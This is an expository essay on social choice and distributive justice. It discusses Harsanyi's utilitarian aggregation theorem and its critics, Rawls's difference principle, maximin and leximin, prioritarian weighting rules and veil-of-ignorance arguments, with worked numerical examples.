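In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) gave a case where the Pareto principle isn't safe even when everybody wants the same thing. Two men want to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win. Suppose each man gets a utility of 1 from winning, 0 from calling off the duel and −5 from losing, and puts his own chance of winning at 90%. Each then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

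Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. The men have opposed interests and incompatible beliefs, and the two disagreements happen to cancel out. Greaves reports in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont drew a principle from cases like this, that people have authority over their own tastes but their beliefs about the facts do not deserve the same deference. Mongin also proved in 1995 that if people differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, a planner who obeys expected utility theory can respect all their unanimous preferences only by following a single person.

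A utilitarian can accept all this and keep the theorem. Everyone agrees on the probabilities in Harsanyi's gambles, and the fruit proof needs only a coin toss. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restricted the Pareto principle to choices where people agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and her probabilities a weighted average of individual probabilities. If she weights the duellists' beliefs equally, she gives each man a 50% chance of winning. Each then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, so she stops the duel.

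This is a good defence of the theorem, but a planner who relies on it will sometimes forbid what everyone involved wants. She also needs her own probabilities for any policy whose effects people dispute, which means most policies.

### Is it a sum of well-being?

Even if all the premises hold, the numbers added up in the theorem describe which gambles are better for a person, whereas Bentham wanted to add up well-being. Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not connected these numbers to well-being, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

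The fruit example shows how adding utilities could rank outcomes differently from adding well-being. Suppose we can measure well-being without using gambles and compare it between people, and that for both Ann and Bob a coconut gives 0 and a banana 1. Suppose also that both are cautious, so their utility is the square root of their well-being. Ann's apple, with a utility of 0.6, then gives her 0.36 units of well-being, and Bob's strawberry, with a utility of 0.8, gives him 0.64. The total is 1, the same as if Ann got a banana and Bob a coconut, so a utilitarian who adds well-being is indifferent between the two outcomes. Harsanyi's planner with equal weights prefers the apple and strawberry, because their average utility is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the banana and coconut.

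Adding the square roots of people's well-being is a prioritarian rule, so the theorem alone doesn't show whether utilitarians or prioritarians are right. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that it establishes a link between attitudes to risk and to inequality. If it is right to be cautious about risks to one's own well-being, it is also right to give priority to the worse off, and if it is right to be neutral towards risk, the plain sum is right.

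Deriving utilitarianism also requires what Broome named Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it offers more expected well-being. On this view, an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing it all is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Broome admits that this is implausible at first sight.

Greaves replies that Sen and Weymark assume a scale of well-being that nobody had fixed. If cubic boxes vary in size, everyone can agree which are bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. She suggests that before the 1940s, talk of well-being was ambiguous in the same way. People could say that one life was better than another, but their usage didn't determine how to measure the difference. Harsanyi chose a measure that fitted existing usage, much as physicists had to choose a meaning for "mass" after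 Einstein, and then showed that utilitarianism is true on that measure. She accepts the separate objection that he established only a weighted sum.

Greaves's reply is strongest if no other measure of well-being is better justified. She considers a few, such as the firing rate of certain neurons if happiness turned out to depend on it, and sees no reason why they should track how much a change matters to a person. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe an alternative that is harder to dismiss, in which people rank changes as well as outcomes. If Ann judges that going from a coconut to an apple is a bigger improvement than going from an apple to a banana, and her other judgements of this kind are consistent, they yield a cardinal scale that Sen could use without any gambles. Greaves's proposal also creates a problem for anyone arguing with prioritarians. If gambles define how much well-being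 people have, nobody can be risk-averse about well-being, so the proposal rules out the prioritarian view by definition rather than by argument.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead accepted Sen's independent measure of well-being. They imagined a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being. They required each person's well-being and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility only to put sure outcomes in the same order. Their crucial assumption was that this utilitarian could extend her ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises.

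By Harsanyi's theorem, she must then also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the sum of well-being and the sum of utilities produce the same ranking. Fleurbaey and Mongin proved that, given enough variety in people's situations, this can happen only if each person's utility is the same as their well-being, apart from the choice of unit and zero. The square-root example fails this test. By total well-being, the apple and strawberry are exactly as good as a banana for one person and a coconut for the other, whichever of them gets the banana. No weighted sum of the square roots gives both ties.

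This vindicates Harsanyi only in part. The weights can still be unequal, and the crucial assumption is false if people are cautious. For example, Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, but the apple gives her well-being of 0.36 and the gamble an expected 0.6. A utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being would make Ann take the gamble even though she is indifferent, which breaks the Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Mongin see no reason for a utilitarian to reject Harsanyi's premises as irrelevant to her own theory. They think the serious doubts are about the premises themselves. A utilitarian with an independent measure of well-being must therefore sometimes choose between respecting people's caution and maximising their total well-being.

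### Adding without comparing

Philosophers disagree about how Harsanyi could get a sum without comparing Ann with Bob. Broome once argued that the theorem assumes such comparisons are possible. Richard Jeffrey thought that we can derive them from the result, by using a fair overall ranking and each person's own ranking to work out whose gain is larger. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Nebel argues that the theorem neither requires comparisons nor supplies them. His argument treats the weights as constants with units, like many of the constants in physics.

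A courier's price list works the same way. Suppose the courier charges 2 dollars per kilogram plus 3 dollars per metre of length, so a 4-kilogram parcel 1 metre long costs 11 dollars. The price combines weight and length, but nobody has to decide whether a kilogram is more than a metre. If the courier switches to grams, the weight becomes 4,000 and the rate becomes 0.002 dollars per gram, so the price is still 11 dollars.

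On this reading, Ann's weight is an amount of overall value per unit of her utility. Multiplying her utilities by ten cuts the weight to a tenth, so the ranking doesn't change. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel argues more broadly that rules for ranking distributions should apply to quantities such as 2 utils, not to the bare number 2. When a calculation appears to depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, the reason is often that it leaves out the units.

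On Nebel's account, the planner can add utilities without first comparing Ann's well-being with Bob's. The weight of 0.5 records how much it matters overall that Ann gets a banana instead of a coconut, which need not be how much Ann gains. But utilitarians also want a unit of well-being to count the same whoever has it, and this has no meaning unless we can compare units between people. Without that comparison, weighting the units equally is neither fair nor unfair, like counting a kilogram and a metre equally when charging for parcels.

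Harsanyi thought a rational and impartial planner must act as if she could compare people's utilities, even when the facts are insufficient. If he was right, then under the theorem she must choose a set of weights and apply them consistently.

When well-being levels are comparable between people, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk narrow the choice by adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility must then depend on their well-being in the same way, and the weights must be equal. The same attitude to risk must also be correct for everyone, which is a strong assumption to accept in order to get equal weights.

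### Whether adding ignores the difference between people

Rawls had a more basic objection to adding. In *A Theory of Justice* he observed that a person can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when someone has a painful operation to be healthy next year. He argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society, as though everyone's gains and losses belonged to one person. But if Ann has the operation and only Bob gets healthier, Bob's gain does not compensate Ann. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

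Harsanyi's defenders can point out that his proof doesn't merge people into one. Ann and Bob have separate rankings throughout, and he saw the Pareto principle as individualist because it leaves no room for the interests of a state or a culture apart from those of its members. Some trade-off is also unavoidable, since anyone who must choose between benefiting Ann and benefiting Bob will disappoint one of them, whether or not they add utilities.

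But Rawls's worry applies to one step of the proof. The proof used the Pareto principle to conclude that shared luck and opposite luck are equally good, because each person's own chances are the same in both. Under shared luck, Ann and Bob always end up with similar things, whereas under opposite luck one of them is certain to get a coconut while the other gets something much better. That difference matters to someone who cares about inequality between people, even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to care about it.

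Suppose a planner can give Ann and Bob 4.9 units of utility each, or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 0. Each prefers the coin toss, which offers 5 on average, so the Pareto principle favours it. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that a planner should decide as she would with full information. If she thinks 4.9 each is better than either result of the toss, she would choose it however the coin landed, so on their view she should choose it now.

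Utilitarians reply that, to be fair to both people, she would be turning down a gamble they both want. Before the toss, neither could complain if she went ahead. This reply is strong when people really do face the same gamble and accept it, but much weaker when a policy has predictable losers, because they never had the chance of gaining that would make the loss acceptable. A sum of utilities treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the totals.

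### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objects to adding utilities by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that turns resources into utility far better than anyone else. Suppose it gains 10 units from every loaf of bread, however many it has eaten, while Ben and Cal would each gain 6 from their only loaf. Giving either loaf to the monster raises the sum, so maximizing the sum leaves Ben and Cal with nothing. Nozick thought any theory with this result was unacceptable.

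For almost any real person, a tenth loaf is worth less than a first, so when people benefit in similar ways, adding utilities favours sharing resources fairly evenly. Derek Parfit gave a different reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), saying that we cannot imagine, even dimly, what a life millions of times better than ours would be like. If we picture an ordinary glutton instead, our disgust at feeding him is weak evidence about how to treat someone with such a life.

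Harsanyi's premises are compatible with an upper limit on everyone's utility, so they don't imply that a utility monster is possible. The version of expected utility theory that Fleurbaey and Mongin use guarantees such a limit. But the limit could be very high, and the example needs only a creature whose limit is far above ours. Relative utilitarianism removes the monster's advantage by scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1, which also gives the same range to someone choosing between two desserts and someone whose life is at stake.

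Utilitarians can also accept Nozick's conclusion and say that if the monster really gains more than Ben and Cal lose, feeding it is better, however unpleasant that sounds. This position is consistent, but it depends entirely on comparing the monster's gains with everyone else's losses. Without a defensible common scale, nobody can establish whether a creature is a utility monster or just complains more than the others.

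## Putting the worst-off first

A rule that puts the worst-off person first would not let Ben and Cal go hungry so that a well-fed utility monster could have another loaf. Economists and philosophers call several such rules "maximin", and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

"Maximin" can refer to a rule for one person under uncertainty, who chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. If P, Q and R were crops and the three rows of the table were one farmer's harvests in three kinds of weather, she would plant Q. Maximin can also refer to a rule that ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person. This rule picks Q too, but it requires Ana and Ben to give something up for Cal, whereas the farmer only weighs her own possible harvests against each other. Rawls's difference principle differs from both rules because it judges a society's institutions by the prospects of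 the least advantaged group.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he avoided the name "maximin" for the difference principle, partly because it might suggest that the main argument for the principle assumes extreme risk aversion. He later said that the rule for uncertainty alone could not justify the principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Harsanyi's (1975) argument in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions therefore applies to the difference principle only to the extent that the principle rests on that rule.

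### Institutions, not slices of cake

The difference principle applies to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, meaning its political constitution and its main economic and social arrangements, such as markets, property law and the family. He chose these because they shape people's prospects from birth. He did not offer the principle as a way to share a cake or to choose a plan for Ana, Ben and Cal. He wrote that "there is simply no answer" to the abstract question of whether one division of a fixed stock among known people is better than another.

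Rawls gives two other principles priority over maximin. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, and people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it must have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. No economic gain justifies an exception, even a gain for the poorest. Rawls would forbid closing some offices to one group even if this made everyone richer, including the people shut out, because they would lose the chance to do demanding public work, which he counted among the main forms of human good.

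We then use the difference principle to choose among the systems that pass both tests. Suppose four systems pass, and the numbers below measure the lifetime prospects of a typical member of each group.

| System | Entrepreneurs | Semi-skilled workers | Unskilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| C | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| D | 60 | 24 | 14 |

The principle selects C, where unskilled workers do best. C is far from equal, but the prospect of doing well may encourage entrepreneurs to do things that also benefit workers. Rawls did not say how often this happens, only that something like this must be true for the inequality to be just. Someone who added up the prospects, weighting each group by its size, would choose D even if there were ten unskilled workers for every entrepreneur.

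Comparing B and D shows that the principle does more than rank societies by their lowest number. Unskilled workers have 14 under both, so maximin ranks the two equally, while leximin ranks D higher because semi-skilled workers have 24 there instead of 16. Rawls leaned towards B, where the entrepreneurs' advantages all help the unskilled and the only fault is that the society could do better still. Under D, entrepreneurs have gained at the expense of unskilled workers, which he thought was the greater fault, other things equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to an idea of reciprocity, that the better-off may gain only in ways that also benefit the worst-off.

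### Why Rawls counted goods

The numbers in the table stand for primary goods, not utility. Rawls wanted a measure that citizens could check and accept in public. He thought they could agree on what people normally need to carry out their plans, but not on how happy each person is or how much each plan is worth. He therefore doesn't consider what people do with their share, and having expensive tastes doesn't entitle anyone to more income.

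Rawls saw it as an advantage that the difference principle, like maximin, needs only level comparisons. But he thought the real question about utilitarianism was whether we should maximise total happiness at all, and that arguing over how to measure utility distracts from it.

Primary goods come in several kinds, so comparing groups by a single index requires weights. Rawls limited this problem by requiring equal liberties and fair opportunities before the difference principle applies, which leaves only income, wealth and the powers that go with positions of authority to be weighted. He also thought we need precise weights only for the least advantaged group, and can find them by asking which combination of goods a typical member would rationally prefer. He admitted that this relies partly on intuition.

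Rawls's method works if the better-off groups have more of everything, which he expected to be common. But suppose warehouse workers earn more than care workers but have less authority. Which group is worst off then depends on how much authority counts compared with pay, so we need the weights before we know whose preferences should supply them. Rawls also found it hard to define the worst-off group without being somewhat arbitrary. He suggested counting everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or using a cut-off such as half the median income.

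### What people can do with the goods

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He imagined a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as somebody else does. Suppose the two share an income of 100 and the other person's utility is the square root of her income. The utilitarian sum is highest when he gets 20 and she gets 80, because she turns money into utility more efficiently. He then has a lower income as well as a disability. Leximin applied to utilities reverses the split, giving him 80 and her 20, which leaves both with a utility of about 4.5. An index of goods would count only income here, so the fair split would be 50 each regardless of his disability, leaving him with a utility of 3.5 and her with 7.1.

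Sen called this a kind of fetishism, because it treats goods as valuable in themselves and ignores what they do for people. He thought the problem extended beyond rare cases, since needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size.

Going back to utility does not solve the problem. If the disabled man is cheerful by nature, he may be as satisfied as anyone else, so even leximin would give him nothing extra, although he still can't get around. Sen proposed comparing people by their basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, eat properly and take part in community life.

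In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls assumed everyone's physical needs and mental capacities are within the normal range. He worried that hard cases would distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving such cases out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Rawls later agreed it would be unfair to use the same index for people with serious disabilities. He assigned their care to other principles, including one for health care based on fair opportunity, but did not work out the details.

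That division of labour is reasonable for serious disabilities, but it doesn't deal with ordinary differences. Two unskilled workers on the same wage still count as equally well off even if one of them has a bad back and lives somewhere cold. Sen's alternative handles these differences better, but its index is no easier to build. He admitted that capabilities need weights too, and that the weights would depend partly on a society's conventions.

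### Breaking a tie

Whatever the numbers measure, maximin can't choose between options that are equally good for the worst-off person. Suppose a new plan, T, gives Ana 4, Ben 20 and Cal 4. The lowest utility is 4 under both Q and T, so maximin ranks them equally. To apply leximin, we write each plan's utilities in increasing order.

| Position | Q | T |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 4 | 4 |
| Second worst-off | **5** | 4 |
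| Best-off | 6 | 20 |

Leximin prefers the plan with the higher number in the first row where they differ, so it picks Q. It ignores Ben's 20, even though T's total is 28 and Q's is 15. So leximin repairs maximin's conflict with the Pareto principle, but it also gives the second worst-off person complete priority over the best-off. *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons* (d'Aspremont, 1994) describes leximin as the most egalitarian rule compatible with the Pareto principle.

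Rawls didn't expect anyone to need the tie-breaking version of his principle. He thought that if a reform brought large benefits to the better-off, there would surely be some way to pass part of the gain on to the worst-off, so there would be no tie.

### A penny against a billion dollars

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 each and Cal has 4, and the only alternative gives everyone 4.01. Both maximin and leximin choose the alternative, even though Ana and Ben each lose almost 96 and Cal gains only 0.01. Sen complained that leximin ignores both "how much" people stand to gain or lose and "how many" of them there are. Both rules would make the same choice if a million people, rather than two, had 100 each.

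A softer rule might give the worse-off person priority over one better-off person, but not necessarily over several. Sen proved that this compromise becomes full leximin if the rule must cover every possible table and satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the example also has an intermediate option with 4.01 for Ana, 100 for Ben and 4.005 for Cal. Moving from the starting point to this option affects only Ana and Cal, so the rule favors Cal's tiny gain. Moving from there to 4.01 for everyone affects only Ben and Cal, so the rule favors Cal again. Since the ranking is transitive, the rule must prefer 4.01 for everyone to the starting point, despite the large losses to both Ana and Ben. With a million people at 100, the same argument takes a million steps, each with a smaller gain for Cal.

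Rawls considered a similar objection, that it seems extraordinary for the justice of raising the prospects of the better-off by a billion dollars to depend on whether the least favoured gain or lose a penny. He replied that this choice doesn't arise in real institutions. The principle applies only to comparisons between systems with equal liberties and fair opportunity. In a competitive economy where people can move between classes, more of them will train for well-paid work, which tends to narrow large gaps.

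Rawls also described a pattern he called chain connection, in which greater advantages for the best-off group, whenever they raise the prospects of the worst-off, also raise the prospects of everyone in between. The moves from A to B and from B to C in the table of systems fit this pattern. He thought it likely in a just society, where institutions serve interests that everyone shares and positions are open to all. If he was right, the difference principle would usually help the middle groups as well as the worst-off.

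Kenneth Arrow thought chain connection was clearly false, and gave the example of cutting both income tax for the rich and welfare payments for the poor. Shenoy and Martin (1983) replied in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* that he had misunderstood it, because chain connection covers only changes from which the poor gain, and in his example they lose.

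This saves the assumption, but the assumption then no longer answers the penny objection. Moving from C to D takes 1 from unskilled workers and gives the other groups 30 and 6. Chain connection holds throughout the table, yet the difference principle forbids the move. Shenoy and Martin give a similar diagram, in which chain connection holds and the sum and maximin still choose differently. Rawls did not make his principle depend on the assumption. He said that where the assumption fails, the better-off should not have a veto over benefits to the least favoured.

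Rawls's defence therefore rests on the claim that institutions rarely or never offer such lopsided choices. Utilitarians respond similarly to the charge that they might approve of slavery, saying that the calculation would never favour it. Rawls accepted that principles of justice may depend on general facts about society, but he also argued that liberty was too important to depend on speculative calculations. A critic could say the same about large losses to almost everyone. Rawls's defence is reasonable for a principle used only to choose among economic systems. It doesn't work for somebody who applies maximin to an arbitrary list of options, which could include a choice like the one between 100 and 4.01.

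### Rules in between

Some compromises between the sum and maximin set a floor. Rawls discussed a view that guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and then maximises average utility. If the floor is 12 and we treat the index as utility, this view picks D from the table of systems. Rawls conceded that it was much harder to argue against than unrestricted utilitarianism. His objections included that people would never stop disagreeing about how high the floor should be, and that above the floor the better-off could still gain at the expense of the worst-off, as they do in D. The second objection is weighty when the loss is large. In D the unskilled lose 1 out of 15, and it is less obvious that they should be able to block everyone else's gains.

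Prioritarianism gives more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is, without setting a floor. The weight depends only on the recipient's own level of utility. A prioritarian rule transforms each person's utility with a function that rises more and more slowly, then adds up the results. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) call a rule "generalized utilitarian" if it adds up utilities transformed by any continuous increasing function. They show that with three or more people, these are exactly the rules that satisfy anonymity, separability, continuity and the strong Pareto principle. These rules include the plain sum but not leximin, which satisfies every condition except continuity.

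A convenient family of such rules has a single parameter, e, which is zero or more and sets how strongly the rule favours the worse off. It goes back to Anthony Atkinson's work on measuring income inequality. Each option's score is the sum over everyone of

u^(1−e) / (1−e), or ln u when e = 1.

A small gain to someone at level u counts in proportion to 1/u^e. Under plan P, Ana has 9 and Cal has 1. If e is 0, a small gain to Cal counts the same as one to Ana, and the rule is the utilitarian sum. Cal's gain counts 3 times as much as Ana's if e is 0.5, 9 times as much if e is 1, and 81 times as much if e is 2.

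| e | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **19** | 15 | 14 | P |
| 0.5 | **14.00** | 13.37 | 11.98 | P |
| 1 | 4.39 | **4.79** | 3.69 | Q |
| 2 | −1.22 | **−0.62** | −1.10 | Q |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The choice switches from P to Q when e reaches about 0.73. By e = 2, R has also overtaken P, so the whole ranking matches maximin's. D'Aspremont notes that the rule approaches leximin as e increases further.

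The rule can get very close to leximin and still reject the trade that makes Cal 0.01 better off and costs Ana and Ben almost everything. It prefers 4.01 for everyone only if e is above about 440. Even a much smaller e limits what one person's gains can justify. At e = 2, if Ana starts at 10, no gain to her can make up for Cal falling from 1 to 0.9. But gains to enough people in her position can, so the number of people who gain still matters, unlike under leximin.

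The formula doesn't determine which e to choose. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* also leaves the choice open. It finds Rawls's case for maximin unconvincing, but concludes that his challenge shows simple addition to be only one of many functions that we might be morally required to maximise.

Multiplying everyone's utility by ten doesn't change the ranking under any of these rules, so the unit can be arbitrary as long as everyone shares it. But every rule in the family except the plain sum depends on where zero is, including the sum of logarithms (the case e = 1). Under P, Cal's 1 is a ninth of Ana's 9. If we add 10 to everyone's utility, his 11 is more than half of her 19, so his claim to priority is weaker.

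Someone therefore has to decide what a utility of zero means. Blackorby and colleagues measure well-being over a whole lifetime and put zero at a neutral life, above which a life is worth living for the person who has it. Some lives may then fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined. One fix is to apply a power function to the positive and negative numbers separately and give extra weight to the negative ones. Blackorby and colleagues report that the only rules of this kind that never favour inequality are ordinary sums in which utilities below zero count for more. Such a rule gives priority to people whose lives are not worth living, but it gives someone at 1 no priority over someone at 9.

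A different curve can avoid the problem of the zero, but it makes the unit matter. If we add up −exp(−u), for example, it makes no difference where zero is, and u can be negative. This rule picks Q from the original table, but it picks P if we divide every number by ten.

If we attach the weights to people's ranks, we need neither a fixed zero nor a fixed unit. A rule related to the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, multiplies the lowest utility by 5, the middle one by 3 and the highest by 1. P and Q then tie at 41, and R gets 26. Adding 10 to everyone's utility raises all three scores by 90, so their order stays the same. But this rule breaks separability. Suppose Cal can rise from 1 to 2 if Ben falls from 6.8 to 5. If Ana has 10 either way, the change lowers the score, because Ben's loss of 1.8 has a weight of 3. If she has 3 either way, Ben is the best-off, so his loss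 has a weight of only 1 and the change raises the score. A planner who can't defend any particular zero can still use this rule if she accepts that Ana's utility can decide a choice that doesn't affect Ana.

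## Choosing without knowing who you will be

Anyone who gives priority to the worse off has to decide how much. Harsanyi and Rawls both thought we could find the right rule by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who in society they would be. Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance, and he called the imagined meeting behind it the original position. People there know general facts about economics and human psychology, but they don't know their own class, talents or goals. Harsanyi had published a similar idea in 1953, four years before Rawls, and they reached opposite conclusions.

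### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi gave the example of a man who prefers capitalism only because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official under socialism, which makes it a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place.

1. A moral judgement about a society is the preference of an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each of its members.
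2. When she imagines being someone, she takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.
3. She can compare different people's utilities on one scale.
4. She is rational, so she maximises expected utility.
5. She therefore prefers the society with the highest average utility.

Under P, the observer has a one-third chance of being Ana with 9, Ben with 9 or Cal with 1, so her expected utility is the average, 6.33. It is 5 under Q and 4.67 under R, so she picks P. With a fixed number of people, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum. The aggregation theorem did not determine the weights, but here everyone's utility has equal weight because the observer is equally likely to be each person.

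### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls thought the parties in the original position should use maximin, though only because their situation is unusual.

1. They have no grounds for estimating how likely they are to end up in any particular position.
2. Rawls's principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and they care little about getting more.
3. Other principles, including average utility, could leave them in a position they could not accept, such as slavery.
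4. Under these three conditions, it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst outcome.
5. They therefore choose Rawls's principles, including the difference principle.

If P, Q and R were social systems, the parties would compare the lowest number in each (1, 4 and 2) and choose Q. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the numbers mean. If 4 is a decent life and 1 and 2 are forms of slavery, Q is a sensible choice. If even 1 is a comfortable life, the parties are giving up a good chance of 9 for protection they hardly need.

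The claim that the parties care little about getting more than the minimum also has a problem if the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These already reflect how much someone cares about a gain, so a person who assigns 4 to the minimum and 9 to something better does care about the difference. The claim makes more sense if the numbers measure primary goods. Suppose each unit of goods up to 4 is worth one unit of utility, and each further unit is worth a tenth. The average utilities are then 3.33 for P, 4.10 for Q and 2.87 for R, so Harsanyi's observer also picks Q. Harsanyi thought that, in general, maximin leads to reasonable decisions only when maximising expected utility would lead to much the same ones.

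Rawls also argued that the parties must be able to keep their agreement after they learn who they are. This argument depends less on the odds. Someone who had agreed to P and turned out to be Cal might be unable to keep the agreement.

### Can the parties do without probabilities?

Rawls accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties used probabilities at all, but he objected to using any without evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid doing so. Suppose someone offers you a choice between 100 dollars if a candidate wins an election and 100 dollars if he loses. Whichever bet you choose, you are in effect treating the outcome it pays on as having a probability of at least one half.

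By the same reasoning, if Ana's and Ben's places are equally likely, anyone who prefers plan Q to plan P is acting as though the chance of being Cal were at least 54%. Maximin would still pick Q if Ana and Ben each had 9,000 under P, a choice that makes sense only if the chance of being Cal is close to 100%.

This is a good argument against using maximin merely because the odds are unknown. It is weaker against someone who rejects P because she could not live by that agreement if she turned out to be Cal.

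Harsanyi also suggested that equal chances might express a moral principle, that everyone's interests should have the same weight at the outset. The lack of evidence then doesn't matter, because the observer isn't estimating anything. But a follower of Rawls can reject that principle.

### The flight and the antibiotic

To show that maximin is a bad rule for everyday choices, Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there the next day. Since she could die in a crash, under maximin she must take the New York job, however safe the flight is and however much she wants to go, and she could never cross a street for the same reason.

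Rawls could agree that she should fly, because his conditions for using maximin don't hold here. She can estimate the chance of a crash from accident records, and she cares a great deal about getting something better than the tedious job.

Harsanyi used a medical example to argue against the difference principle itself. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would allow one patient, who is otherwise healthy, to recover, and would give the other, who has terminal cancer, a few more months to live. Harsanyi took the difference principle to favour the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the drug would do the other patient much more good.

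Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", and that he did not mean it to tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", because a country also has to decide whether scarce medical care should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision can affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a decision would have to involve before different moral principles applied.

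Harsanyi's question overlooks Rawls's distinction between the institutions that shape people's lives and the decisions made within them. Even a huge hospital lacks the basic structure that a tiny country has. But Harsanyi's revised example is still a problem for Rawls, because a national policy on medical care is hard to classify as a decision within an institution. Rawls could set it aside only by assuming that everyone's health is in the normal range, and Sen had good reasons to object to that assumption.

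Harsanyi later warned that giving the worst-off absolute priority could lead to redistribution extreme enough to start a civil war. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark point out in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that economists have often used maximin to design taxes without getting extreme results, because incentives limit how much it is worth taxing the rich. Harsanyi himself thought maximin was a useful approximation for questions about taxes.

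### Is the observer a utilitarian?

The economist John Roemer argues in *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian* (2010) that the observer may be averaging the wrong quantity. His example has two people, Alicia and Bogdan, who care only about their own welfare. Each gets √x units of welfare from x dollars. They also enjoy gambling, so a gamble gives them the square root of its average payout. An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing gives Alicia √50, or about 7.1, units of welfare. Getting 100 dollars for certain would give her 10 units and getting nothing would give her 0, an average of 5. She therefore always prefers the gamble with the higher average payout, and her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the number of dollars.

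Suppose the observer can give Alicia 100 dollars and Bogdan nothing, or give each of them 36. If she weights them equally, she compares an average of 50 with one of 36 and chooses the unequal split. But average welfare is 5 under the unequal split and 6 under the equal one, so a utilitarian who cares about welfare would choose the equal split. Roemer thinks one can still defend the observer's rule, but not as utilitarianism.

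This is Sen's objection to the aggregation theorem in a new setting. Greaves gives the same reply to both, that nobody had fixed a separate scale of well-being that the utilities could fail to match. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Roemer's example does specify such a scale, but it depends on the thrill of gambling. If that thrill is part of Alicia's welfare, we could say that winning 100 dollars in a gamble is a different outcome from receiving it without gambling, and her utilities would no longer depend only on the number of dollars.

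*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (2010) distinguishes accidents of birth, which determine whom the observer becomes, from life chances, the risks that person then faces. In Diamond's kidney case, two people need one kidney. If A is certain to get it, the observer has an even chance of getting it because she has an even chance of being A. If a coin decides, she has an even chance whoever she is. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between these options. An observer who treats the two kinds of chance differently can prefer the coin toss. She then follows a more general rule than Harsanyi's, which can account for fairness and for people's different attitudes to risk.

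### A more cautious observer

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) accepts that you have an equal chance of being anyone and that different people's utilities can be compared, but denies that rational people must maximise expected utility. She thinks they can reasonably differ in how much they worry about bad outcomes. Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For someone who maximises expected utility, the weight is the chance itself. A cautious person might square the chance, so that a chance of 2/3 gets a weight of 4/9.

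P guarantees the observer 1 and gives her a two-thirds chance of 8 more. This cautious person squares the chance, so she values P at 1 + 4/9 × 8 = 4.56. Q guarantees 4, with a two-thirds chance of 1 more and a one-third chance of another 1, so she values it at 4 + 4/9 + 1/9, which is also 4.56. R is worth 2.89. With three people, squaring the chances gives the same ranking as the Gini-related rule with weights of 5, 3 and 1. Buchak's argument thus gives a reason for weighting people by rank, because the weights express the caution of someone who could turn out to be anyone.

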